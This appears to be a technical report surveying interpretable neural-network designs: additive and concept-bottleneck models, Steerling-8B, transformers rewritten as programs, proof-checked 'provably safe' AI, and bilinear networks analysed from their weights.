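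The third row is odd because continuous inputs make the question easier for splines. An input with a small effect matters only if the others can bring the total to just below the threshold. When inputs take discrete values, checking this is like asking whether some numbers in a list add up to a target. When inputs vary continuously, the total can take any value between its minimum and maximum, so the check requires only those two numbers.

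### What an additive model cannot compute

For any additive function of two inputs,

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0,

because f₁(1), f₁(0), f₂(1) and f₂(0) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, and the four copies of b cancel. For the product x₁·x₂, the same expression equals 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. So no additive model computes the product, however large its component networks are. It can't come very close either. The errors at the four corners, combined with the same signs, must come to −1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more in size. The model x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4 has an error of exactly 1/4 at every corner, which is the best possible.

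The expression equals −1 for the maximum of two numbers, so the three-neuron network from the start of this report also has no additive equivalent. Adding a final threshold sometimes helps. For example, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 ≥ 0 is true exactly when both inputs are 1. But a threshold doesn't help with "exactly one of the two is 1", which requires non-negative scores at (1,0) and (0,1) and negative scores at (0,0) and (1,1). In an additive model, the first two scores have the same sum as the last two, so this is impossible.

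Designers can add a term for each pair of inputs, which lets the network represent the product. But with 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairs to plot. The worst-case drops also no longer simply add up, so the algorithm above doesn't apply directly.

### Coefficients that depend on the input

Self-explaining networks, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, keep the sum but let each term depend on the whole input. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, write the general form as

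f(x) = φ₀ + α₁(x)·x₁ + … + αₙ(x)·xₙ,

where φ₀ is a constant and a neural network computes the coefficients αᵢ(x). The xᵢ can be features that another network has extracted from an image or a text.

This form can represent the product x₁x₂ with either α₁(x) = x₂ and α₂(x) = 0, or α₁(x) = 0 and α₂(x) = x₁. The first choice attributes the whole result to x₁, and the second attributes it to x₂. The architecture guarantees that the contributions add up to the output, but that isn't enough to make them a good explanation.

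To make the coefficients more meaningful, training penalises them for differing from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. A coefficient equal to the gradient would correctly predict the effect of a small change. But at (1,1) the gradient of the product is (1,1), so coefficients that matched it would give contributions adding up to 2, while the output is 1. Setting φ₀ to −1 corrects the total at this point but not at others. The network therefore can't match the gradient everywhere and still compute the product, so the gap between its coefficients and the gradient has to be measured. Ji and colleagues warn that without constraints of this kind the contributions can reflect spurious correlations or hidden interactions between features.

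### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Explaining a model's answer in terms of its inputs is useful when the inputs are income and collateral, but much less useful when they are pixels. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predict a list of named concepts and then compute the answer from those predictions alone. A bird classifier might predict wing colour and beak shape, then use them to predict the species. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the answers, and penalises errors in either. A user can overwrite a concept that the model got wrong and see how the answer changes.

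The architecture guarantees that two inputs with the same concept values get the same answer. If the last step is a weighted sum, the sum also gives each concept's exact contribution. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that a concept's value means what its name suggests. Suppose a unit named "has wings" outputs 0.90 for sparrows and 0.91 for gulls. A person would read both values as "yes". If the next layer computes 1,000·(c − 0.905) from the unit's value c, it gets −5 for sparrows and +5 for gulls, so the network can tell the two species apart from the wing unit alone.

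Leakage occurs when a concept unit carries information that its name doesn't describe. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that the numerical attribution remains correct when this happens. Changing a unit named "has wings" still changes the output by the stated amount, even though the name is an incomplete description of what the unit encodes.

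Leakage can arise because penalizing wrong answers trains the concept units to carry any information that improves the answer. One remedy is to give the final step the true concept labels during training, so that it can't learn to use extra information in the predicted values. Madsen and colleagues tested a partial version on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters outside its embeddings. In one run, the probability of using the true labels fell from 1 to 0.5 and stayed there, while in the other it fell to zero. A language model then rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well the words that each concept's vector promoted most strongly matched the concept's name. The average rating rose to about 3.7 in the first run but leveled off near 2.6 in the second.

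The two runs performed about equally well on language tasks, so task scores did not reveal that the names fitted less well in one of them. The experiment measures leakage only indirectly, since a poor match between vector and name can have other causes. A direct test would check whether a unit's activation predicts facts unrelated to its name.

### Guide Labs' language model

Madsen and colleagues ran this experiment while developing Steerling-8B, a language model that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling-8B as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

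Steerling-8B is a transformer with 32 layers and about eight billion parameters. It is a diffusion model trained to fill in masked tokens, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly from left to right. Guide Labs built an automatic system to label passages of the training text with 33,732 named concepts, then trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens in two stages.

A concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer. It splits the final vector h for each token position into three parts:

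h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts, u is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learned by itself, and the residual ε is whatever is left over. At each position, the finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. The output layer is linear, so the score of a candidate token y, whose output vector is W_y, splits in the same way:

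score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

This equation is exact for every input, but it is a weak guarantee. The residual is defined as h − k − u, so the equation would still hold if k and u were random vectors. Guide Labs, in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, says that the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". That is too strong, because the residual passes on everything the concepts miss and most of the concepts have no label from the training data. Whether the split is informative depends on quantities that Madsen and colleagues had to measure:

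| Claim | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each token's score is the sum of its concept terms and a residual | Construction | Exact for every input |
| Concepts account for most of the score | Measurement on held-out text | 87.6%, named and unnamed together |
| Concept vectors match their names | Ratings by a language model | 3.77 out of 5 |
| Adding a concept's vector steers the text towards it | Ratings by a language model | 1.25 out of 2 for the concept, 1.06 out of 2 for text quality |

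The 87.6% figure doesn't measure how much the named concepts contribute by themselves. The explanation also covers only the end of the network. It can show that a concept raised a token's score, but an ordinary 32-layer transformer computes how active the concept is. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't claim the whole model is understandable to humans.

In the release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs also says the model can trace any token to its training data. Madsen and colleagues make a narrower claim in the technical report, that the system retrieves training passages that resemble the output. They don't claim that those passages caused it.

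An outside test found little practical benefit from editing the concepts. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model could recognise patients who needed urgent care from written descriptions. On the cases written by a physician, it missed 85 hazards and caught 47. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most associated with recognising that type of hazard and overwrote their activations at several strengths. Surprisingly, the best setting was to switch the concepts off. This corrected 17 of the 85 misses but turned 25 of the 47 correct answers into misses. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones.

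Basu and colleagues wrongly describe all the model's concepts as medical. They also overwrote activations in the concept module, whereas Guide Labs steers by adding vectors in earlier layers, so the test doesn't rule out better results with another method. But they did somewhat better with an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Adding a direction they had found after training corrected 19 of 79 misses and made only 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. Apparently, you can know exactly how each concept contributes to the next token without knowing which concepts to change to correct a whole answer.

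### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She argued that this need not reduce accuracy, contrary to common belief. When data consist of meaningful variables, as in medical or criminal records, many models often fit about equally well, so one of them is likely to be simple.

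Results on tabular data support her. Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee*, built an additive network that selects a few inputs and learns a curve for each. On six datasets, including heart disease, credit risk and recidivism, it did about as well as ordinary neural networks or better. (The guarantee in their title limits the prediction error on new data and doesn't concern the model's reasoning.)

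Images are harder because a single pixel means little without its neighbours. Even the contrast between two pixels, |x₁ − x₂|, gives −2 in the four-corner expression above, so an additive model of raw pixels can't compute it. Concept bottlenecks avoid this by using an ordinary network to process the pixels. Koh and colleagues reported competitive accuracy in grading knee X-rays and identifying birds, two tasks for which experts already had lists of relevant concepts. If the list is incomplete, the bottleneck discards useful information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed a looser version in 2022 to recover the lost accuracy, but it also gives information more ways to bypass the named concepts.

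Steerling-8B is the largest test so far for language. Its base version averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, slightly above Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but well below Llama 3 8B (60.0%), Gemma 7B (60.4%), the diffusion model LLaDA 8B (61.8%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, against 55.4% for Llama 3 8B. The comparison models all date from 2025 or earlier, and none is close to today's frontier. They used 2 to 16 times as much training compute as Steerling-8B, so the concept module is probably not responsible for the whole gap.

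Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute. They conclude that the module imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. This is plausible, since the module's share of the parameters falls from about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling-8B. But they didn't train an eight-billion-parameter model without the module, so the penalty at that size is an extrapolation.

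The residual may also explain much of why performance drops so little, because it lets the transformer's final vector reach the output layer unchanged. When Madsen and colleagues removed it from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, concepts accounted for 100% of every score by construction, but the prediction loss was clearly worse throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four continuations, fell from about 36% to 31% (guessing gives 25%). They kept the residual because they didn't know how this penalty would grow in a larger model. Language models seem to lose little performance when their scores can be broken down exactly, but the stronger guarantee that nothing bypasses the concepts reduced performance substantially in the one direct comparison they made.

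## Networks that can be rewritten as programs

A more ambitious design than Steerling-8B's concept module would make every layer readable, so that researchers could write out the whole network as code. They can attempt this by constraining a transformer during training so that it converts exactly into a program, or by training a network without that constraint and looking for a program in it afterwards.

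### Transformers trained to be programs

In 2021 Weiss and colleagues published RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers compute. Its two main operations, *select* and *aggregate*, together correspond to attention. *Select* marks the pairs of positions that satisfy some condition, and *aggregate* collects values from the marked positions. Lindner and colleagues later wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead converted a transformer trained on data into Python, which required severely restricting the transformer's architecture.

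In a Transformer Program, the residual stream is a list of named variables, each with its own slots, rather than a running sum in which the layers' contributions overlap. Each component reads a fixed set of variables and writes its result to new slots, so it never changes existing variables.

An attention head compares a "query" variable at the current position with a "key" variable at the other positions. A table of zeros and ones, with exactly one 1 in each row, pairs each query value with a single key value. The head attends to the closest position with that key value, or to the start marker if there is none, and copies one variable from there. A second type of head counts the matching positions instead. Each MLP is a lookup table. With two input variables of eight possible values each, the table has 64 rows.

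Gradient descent can't make all-or-nothing choices, so training starts with weighted mixtures of the options and gradually sharpens them. At the end, the most probable option replaces each mixture, and every head converts into a function made of if-statements. The program gives the same output as the finished discrete network on every input. This guarantee, like others for a whole model class, doesn't establish that the program solves the task. The final classifier is also still a table of real-valued weights that add up to a score for each possible answer.

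### A rule with two attention heads

Friedman and colleagues' smallest example has two layers with one attention head each and no MLPs. The input alternates letters and digits and ends with a letter. The model has to return the digit that followed that letter earlier in the input. For a1b2b2a, the answer is 1.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
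| Output of head 1 | start | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The first head copies the previous token. The second head finds the closest position where the first head's output equals the current token, and copies the token from that position. At position 7 the current token is "a", the only match is position 2, and the head copies "1". In simplified code:

```
prev[i]   = token[i-1]
answer[i] = token[j], for the closest j where prev[j] == token[i]
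```

You can prove this rule is right without testing it. The first head outputs a letter only at a position holding a digit that came right after that letter, so the second head can copy only a digit that followed the current letter. If the letter is new, nothing matches, and the second head falls back to the start marker, which the classifier can translate into "unknown".

The learned code differs from the simplified version in one place. It lists the previous position case by case, and for position 9 it gives 0 instead of 8. The error is harmless because position 9 always holds a letter, and the previous token matters to the second head only at digits. The error is obvious in the code, but no test of the model's outputs on this task would reveal it.

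### How well the programs perform

Friedman and colleagues tested their programs on seven algorithmic tasks, using sequences of at most 8 or 16 symbols. The programs were more than 99% accurate on five tasks, including sorting and reversing a string, and 76% accurate on the hardest, listing the distinct symbols in order of frequency. Standard transformers did better on most of the tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the most difficult setting. On a small natural-language task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words, the best program had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for the best standard transformer. Both models were tiny, so this doesn't show that larger models could be restricted in the same way without losing accuracy.

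These accuracies count individual output symbols. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 models on nine tasks and also counted how often the whole answer was right:

| Task | Symbols correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Matching two kinds of bracket | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Ranking by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
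| Adding numbers of up to two digits, with position hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| The same without hints | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Changes to the training data, model size and length of training raised the last figure to 76.3%. Friedman and colleagues had already blamed the training method more than the architecture, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program by hand that training failed to find. Lee and colleagues' results are consistent with this. During one addition run, the model got 90.5% of answers right while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2% right.

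Lee and colleagues' most instructive case is a program that counts how often each symbol occurs. It was correct on its entire test sample but failed on seven copies of the symbol 4. The code counted seven correctly but then returned six, because "seven" had never occurred as an answer in the training data and the classifier had no label for it. A second model with the same architecture failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, or about one in 8,000. After the researchers added examples with large counts, all five retrained models were correct on every possible input. This guarantees correctness, but only for inputs of one to seven symbols from an alphabet of six. For a related task, a logical solver took about 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven and hadn't finished length eight after eight hours, so they ran the program on every input instead.

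### Programs recovered after training

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, started from recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state h. The new state is f(h, x), where x is the next item, and the output is g(h). Their method, MIPS, recovers a program in four steps:

1. It searches for the smallest network that solves the task with perfect test accuracy.
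2. It simplifies the weights by changing the coordinates of the hidden state, which doesn't affect the outputs, and rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It looks for whole numbers or bits in the hidden states. If one coordinate takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values encode 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. It tabulates f and g on these codes, searches for the shortest formulas that fit the tables, and inserts them into a Python loop.

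MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, such as adding binary numbers and summing the last few items of a list. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when asked to write the code from examples, but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded tasks that the recurrent networks couldn't learn, so the score measures only how often MIPS could extract a program from a network that had learned its task. Extraction tended to fail when the hidden states were noisy or encoded continuous quantities.

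For binary addition, MIPS found the method that children learn at school. At each place it adds the two bits and the carry, writes down the last bit of the sum and carries the rest. Michaud and colleagues then proved, in the verification language Dafny, that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. You can see why by checking the eight possible combinations of two bits and a carry. In each, the sum equals the output bit plus twice the new carry, so a result that is correct so far stays correct after the next place, however long the numbers are. But the proof covers only the program. The network could still go wrong on an input that nobody tried, so the guarantee applies only if you run the program instead.

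Two papers from 2026 extend this work to transformers. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. It constrained a transformer so that each variable is a single number, each head copies one number from an earlier position, and each small MLP turns two numbers into one. After training, it fitted a formula to every MLP. The extracted programs were perfect on the test data for 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS on the same tasks. The method also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a damped oscillator. For the task of finding the larger of two consecutive numbers, it recovered x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the same formula as in the hand-checked network at the start of this report. That formula is a tidied version of the extracted program, which differs from the true maximum by about 0.002 on average.

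The method in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does not require the model to be specially trained. Huang and colleagues proved that a GPT-2-type transformer can be translated exactly into a dialect of RASP if its normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, behave linearly. The translation gives every path through the network its own variable, so its length grows exponentially with depth. A one-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model for the same task became one of 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then removed whatever had little effect on the output, and both programs shrank to three lines, which count the characters and favour the most common one.

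An extraction counted as successful if the short program matched the network's whole answer on at least 90% of sampled inputs. Among tasks where some model also worked on inputs longer than those in its training data, extraction succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and on 9 of 14 simple formal languages. Extraction failed for every model that failed on longer inputs, perhaps because these models had learned a collection of special cases that no short program could reproduce.

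| Method | Link between program and network | Largest inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer Programs | Exact on every input | 32-word sentences |
| MIPS | Agreement on test data | Lists of 20 items |
| Decompiling to RASP | At least 90% agreement on samples | Strings of 150 symbols |

### Trusting only the proof checker

Tegmark, a co-author of the MIPS paper, had proposed a use for extracted programs the year before. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that powerful AI should run only as proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Such code comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. Producing it takes four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and writing the proof. Humans would control the specification, with AI assistance, and leave the other steps to machines. Hardware would run only code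 whose proof passed the check.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to trust the AI that does the work. A proof checker is a small program that confirms each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it rejects a false proof whatever the author's motives. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed code will generally not be a neural network, because the insides of language models look too messy to verify. Instead, networks would discover the algorithms, and AI-assisted interpretability would convert those algorithms into code.

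Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, generalise the proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They ask for a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the AI meets the specification relative to that model. They credit the separation between specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution to an earlier scheme by Eric Drexler.

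The untrusted AI might also write a network. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small game-playing networks without training them. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), a first follow-up study has verified some discrete decision policies by model checking, which examines every state a system can reach.

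### What cheap proofs change

In 2023, writing the proofs looked like one of the two hardest steps. Tegmark and Omohundro note that people had verified the seL4 operating-system kernel only "with gargantuan effort". In mathematics, fifteen people needed six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, an early part of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. A contributor to a forum of the Lean community (2024), which maintains a widely used proof checker, called it "hopeless" for humans to formalise the whole classification and suggested it as a challenge for AI.

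The AI needed less than two years. *AI写下近百万行代码* ("AI writes nearly a million lines of code"; Han, 2026) reported that a team led from Tsinghua University had used AI to go beyond the Feit–Thompson theorem in seven months. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) then announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, had formalised the complete classification, turning a proof of about 15,000 pages into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They also found and resolved 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. Before that, Anthropic's Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026).

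*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports that Lean's kernel, the small core of the checker, verified every logical step, so nobody has to read the 43 million lines. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed this division of labour, and it now works at a scale that seemed out of reach when they wrote.

Axiom's work is weaker evidence about neural networks because its agents started from a detailed human proof, whereas nobody has written even an informal argument for why a large trained network behaves as it does. Checking a sufficient reason for a multilayer network is also coNP-complete, so unless NP equals coNP (which most researchers doubt), some true statements of this kind have no short proof for any prover to find. Making proofs easier to produce helps when a short enough proof exists and the obstacle was finding it.

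### Specifications, language and length

Someone still has to specify what to prove. This was a small part of the work for the classification. Van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, wrote the formal statement in Lean seven years before there was a formal proof. But the statement relies on definitions of 26 exceptional groups, and the checker would accept a proof about a wrongly defined group. There is no agreed statement of "do no harm" to formalise. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that many valuable specifications are easy to write, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, and that work should begin there. This seems right for computer security, but it postpones the harder cases.

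A proof about the physical world also depends on assumptions about that world. In a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible, because a proof based on current physics may become irrelevant when physical theories change. The guarantee proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues holds only relative to a stated world model, so an auditor can see what it assumes but still has to judge whether those assumptions are true.

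Another objection is that some tasks, such as producing fluent English, may have no short program. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that simple RASP programs could express whole language models, because the training data is so varied. They suggest looking for small programs inside these models. The two-head rule above is a promising candidate because researchers have found the same pattern, called an induction head, in real language models. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that an inscrutable AI could instead be required to prove that each action it recommends is safe. That might make the AI safer to use, but it would not guarantee anything about its internal reasoning.

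If the program is long, it may be no easier to read than the weights. Lee and colleagues' programs for ranking by frequency each have more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could trace individual errors through the code but couldn't recover the full algorithm, even though the task takes only a few lines to program by hand. Friedman and colleagues concede that learned programs can be complicated and unintuitive, but argue that a person can still follow information from step to step with an ordinary debugger and treat a large program as a collection of readable rules. The example of the missing "seven" supports their view, since reading the code revealed the cause of the failure and suggested the remedy.

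In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested whether an AI could do the reading, as proponents might hope. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, but no tools and no way to run the networks. The model did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers, but Ahmed found no sign that it traced the computation between them. When he reordered the output labels of one network, the model still grouped the outputs correctly, but every class name it assigned was wrong, apparently because it remembered the dataset's usual order. These were mostly single runs, and a model with tools might do much better.

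For now, there is a trade-off between exactness and brevity. Huang and colleagues' 16-million-line translation reproduces its network exactly if the normalisation layers are linear, but it is too long to be useful to a reader. The three-line version is easy to understand, but its agreement with the network has only been measured on samples, not proved.

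## Bilinear networks, which can be analysed exactly from their weights

An exact description of a network can be shorter than millions of lines of code if its layers compute functions that are easy to analyse with algebra. A bilinear layer multiplies pairs of inputs and adds up the results, so its outputs are polynomials. Linear algebra can split these polynomials into simple terms using only the weights and no data.

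### What the activation function hides

In an ordinary layer, ReLU(Wx) equals m(x) ⊙ (Wx). Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and m(x) has a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. If you knew m(x), you could treat the layer as a linear map. But Sharkey (2023) points out in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* that the only general way to find m(x) is to run the input through the layer, which is circular if the aim is to understand what the layer will do. In a layer of n neurons, m(x) can take up to 2ⁿ values.

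Deleting the ReLU would make the layer easy to analyse but nearly useless, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single one. Gated layers avoid this problem. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several of them in place of the usual MLP, and variants are now common in language models. They compute

P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)),

where σ is an activation function and P is a table of output weights. If you delete σ here, the multiplication still keeps the layer nonlinear. What remains, P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)), is a bilinear layer.

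One neuron of this layer computes (w·x)(v·x), which is a weighted sum of products xᵢxⱼ. Now pick any direction in the layer's output, such as the score for the digit 5. Adding up the neurons' contributions to that score gives

xᵀQx = the sum of Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all i and j,

where the matrix Q has one entry for each pair of inputs. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are equal, you can replace Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ by their average without changing any output, which makes Q symmetric.

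### Splitting the output into squares

Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_d of length one (its eigenvectors), each with a number λᵢ (its eigenvalue), such that

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + … + λ_d(v_d·x)².

Each term measures how far the input points along one direction, squares the result and weights it. The equation holds for every input.

The product x₁x₂ is a simple example. No additive model can compute it, but a single bilinear neuron can. Its matrix Q has zeros on the diagonal and 1/2 in the other two places. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1/2, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −1/2. Substituting them gives

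x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4.

For inputs (3, 1), the output is (16 − 4)/4 = 3. If either input is zero, the two squares are equal, so the output is zero. The output is positive when the inputs have the same sign and negative when their signs differ.

The decomposition also bounds the error from approximating the layer. Dropping every term whose eigenvalue is at most ε in absolute value changes the output by at most ε times the squared length of x, because the squares (vᵢ·x)² add up to that squared length. If only a few eigenvalues are larger than ε, their terms give a short description of the layer with a proven error bound for all inputs up to a given length.

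The largest eigenvalue determines the highest output among inputs of a given length. But if each entry of the input must be 0 or 1, finding the highest output is NP-hard, because it includes the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

A bilinear layer is also limited in what it can compute. It gives x and −x the same output unless a constant 1 is added to the inputs, which supplies linear and constant terms. Even then, it can't compute max(x₁, x₂) exactly, because max has a sharp corner where x₁ = x₂ and polynomials are smooth. On the unit square, the best approximation from one bilinear layer is (x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)² + 1/8)/2, which is off by up to 1/16.

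### What the eigenvectors looked like in trained models

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, first applied this method to classifiers with one bilinear layer, trained on small images of handwritten digits and clothing. They took the output direction for each class, computed its eigenvectors and displayed them as images. For the digit 5, the two largest positive terms detected the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. Negative terms tended to detect strokes that would turn the 5 into something else. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero, and keeping only a handful per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

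When Pearce and colleagues trained without added noise, the images were less clear because the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge. This made the overfitting visible from the weights alone. The researchers used those pixels to hand-build a mask that made the model misclassify digits.

They also ran one test with a known answer. A classifier in a public challenge had learned to output "true" when an image resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. Other researchers had worked out this rule using the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task, and its only eigenvector with a large eigenvalue was the image of that 1. Their method could not have analysed the original classifier, which wasn't bilinear.

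For language models, Pearce and colleagues needed meaningful output directions, which they took from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few features from a long list. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, they looked at a feature that promotes words like "good" and "safe". It became active when a negation such as "not" occurred together with features that promote negative words. Its two outlying eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66, much like the pair for x₁x₂, and the circuit works the same way. A sentiment feature alone activates both terms about equally, so they cancel, while adding a negation strengthens the positive term. Together, the two terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

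They then studied many features in this model and in two larger ones, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75, counting only inputs where the feature was active. However, the correlation depends heavily on the autoencoder. When they trained one 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. The split into squares is exact for any output direction, but whether a few squares are enough depends on the direction, and these directions came from data.

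### Stacking layers without writing out the polynomial

Each further bilinear layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs in pairs, which doubles the degree of the polynomial. Three layers give degree 8, and 32 layers would give a degree of more than four billion. Even a degree 8 polynomial is too large to write out, because with 256 input values and a constant, the full table of coefficients has 257⁸ entries, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, for each output.

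The weight matrices of three such layers contain only about 400,000 numbers. A tensor network represents the polynomial in this compact form, as a tree in which each layer multiplies two identical copies of everything below it. An algorithm can then compute properties of the whole polynomial by processing each layer once.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, used this structure to simplify trained networks. Starting from the input, their algorithm rewrites each layer to make its outputs perpendicular and moves the remainder into the next layer. It then works back from the output to find which directions in each layer matter most to the complete polynomial, and deletes the others. Running time grows linearly with depth, but with the fourth power of layer width.

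Dooms and colleagues prove that, for any chosen ε, the algorithm can keep enough directions for the simplified polynomial's coefficients to have a relative error of at most ε, measured by the root of the sum of squares. But for an input of length r, an error in the coefficients can change a three-layer network's output by as much as the error times r⁸, which is 6,561 times the error when r = 3. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work.

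On a three-layer classifier of house-number photographs, the simplification removed about 70% of the dimensions without changing the accuracy of 85%. After the algorithm rewrote the network, interactions with the constant made up about 90% of the size of the first two layers, so these layers were close to linear. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they resembled digits. Analysing each layer separately did not reveal this, because no layer looked simple by itself. The researchers expect deeper networks with more complicated interactions to be harder to interpret.

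### Attention as a polynomial

Ordinary attention gets its proportions from the softmax function, which involves exponentials and a division. Sharkey's analysis of a one-layer transformer left these proportions as they were, so it is exact only once you know them for a given text. Bilinear attention replaces them with the product of two scores:

weight(i, j) = (qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ),

where each q and k is a linear function of the activations at token i or j. The weight multiplies four linear functions and the information it carries adds one more, so the layer is a polynomial of degree 5.

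With this replacement, attention weights can be negative and don't add up to one, so they are no longer the proportions that Ladner and Althoff found fairly easy to interpret. However, the replacement can make long texts faster to process. According to *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* (Riggs, 2026), an efficient implementation takes time proportional to the length of the text instead of its square. By Riggs's formula, this saves time beyond about 16,000 tokens for attention heads with 128 dimensions.

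### Proving that two networks are the same

Researchers usually compare networks by running both on sample inputs or by comparing their weights. Samples can miss behaviour that occurs elsewhere, and two networks with very different weights can compute the same function. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a measure for polynomial networks that avoids both problems. For networks f and g, their tensor similarity is

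sim(f, g) = E[f(x)·g(x)] / √(E[‖f(x)‖²]·E[‖g(x)‖²]),

where E is the average over inputs whose entries are independent and normally distributed. For polynomials, these averages have exact formulas in terms of the coefficients, so the calculation needs no samples.

The similarity lies between −1 and 1, and it equals 1 exactly when f is a positive multiple of g on every input. This is because every polynomial corresponds to exactly one symmetric table of coefficients, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality two tables have similarity 1 only if one is a positive multiple of the other.

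A network with one neuron that computes x₁x₂ and a network with two neurons that computes ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4 have different weights but compute the same function, so their similarity is 1. Deleting the second neuron leaves (x₁ + x₂)²/4, and the similarity with x₁x₂ falls to about 0.58. A test on data in which x₁ always equals x₂ would not detect the deletion, because the two formulas agree on those inputs.

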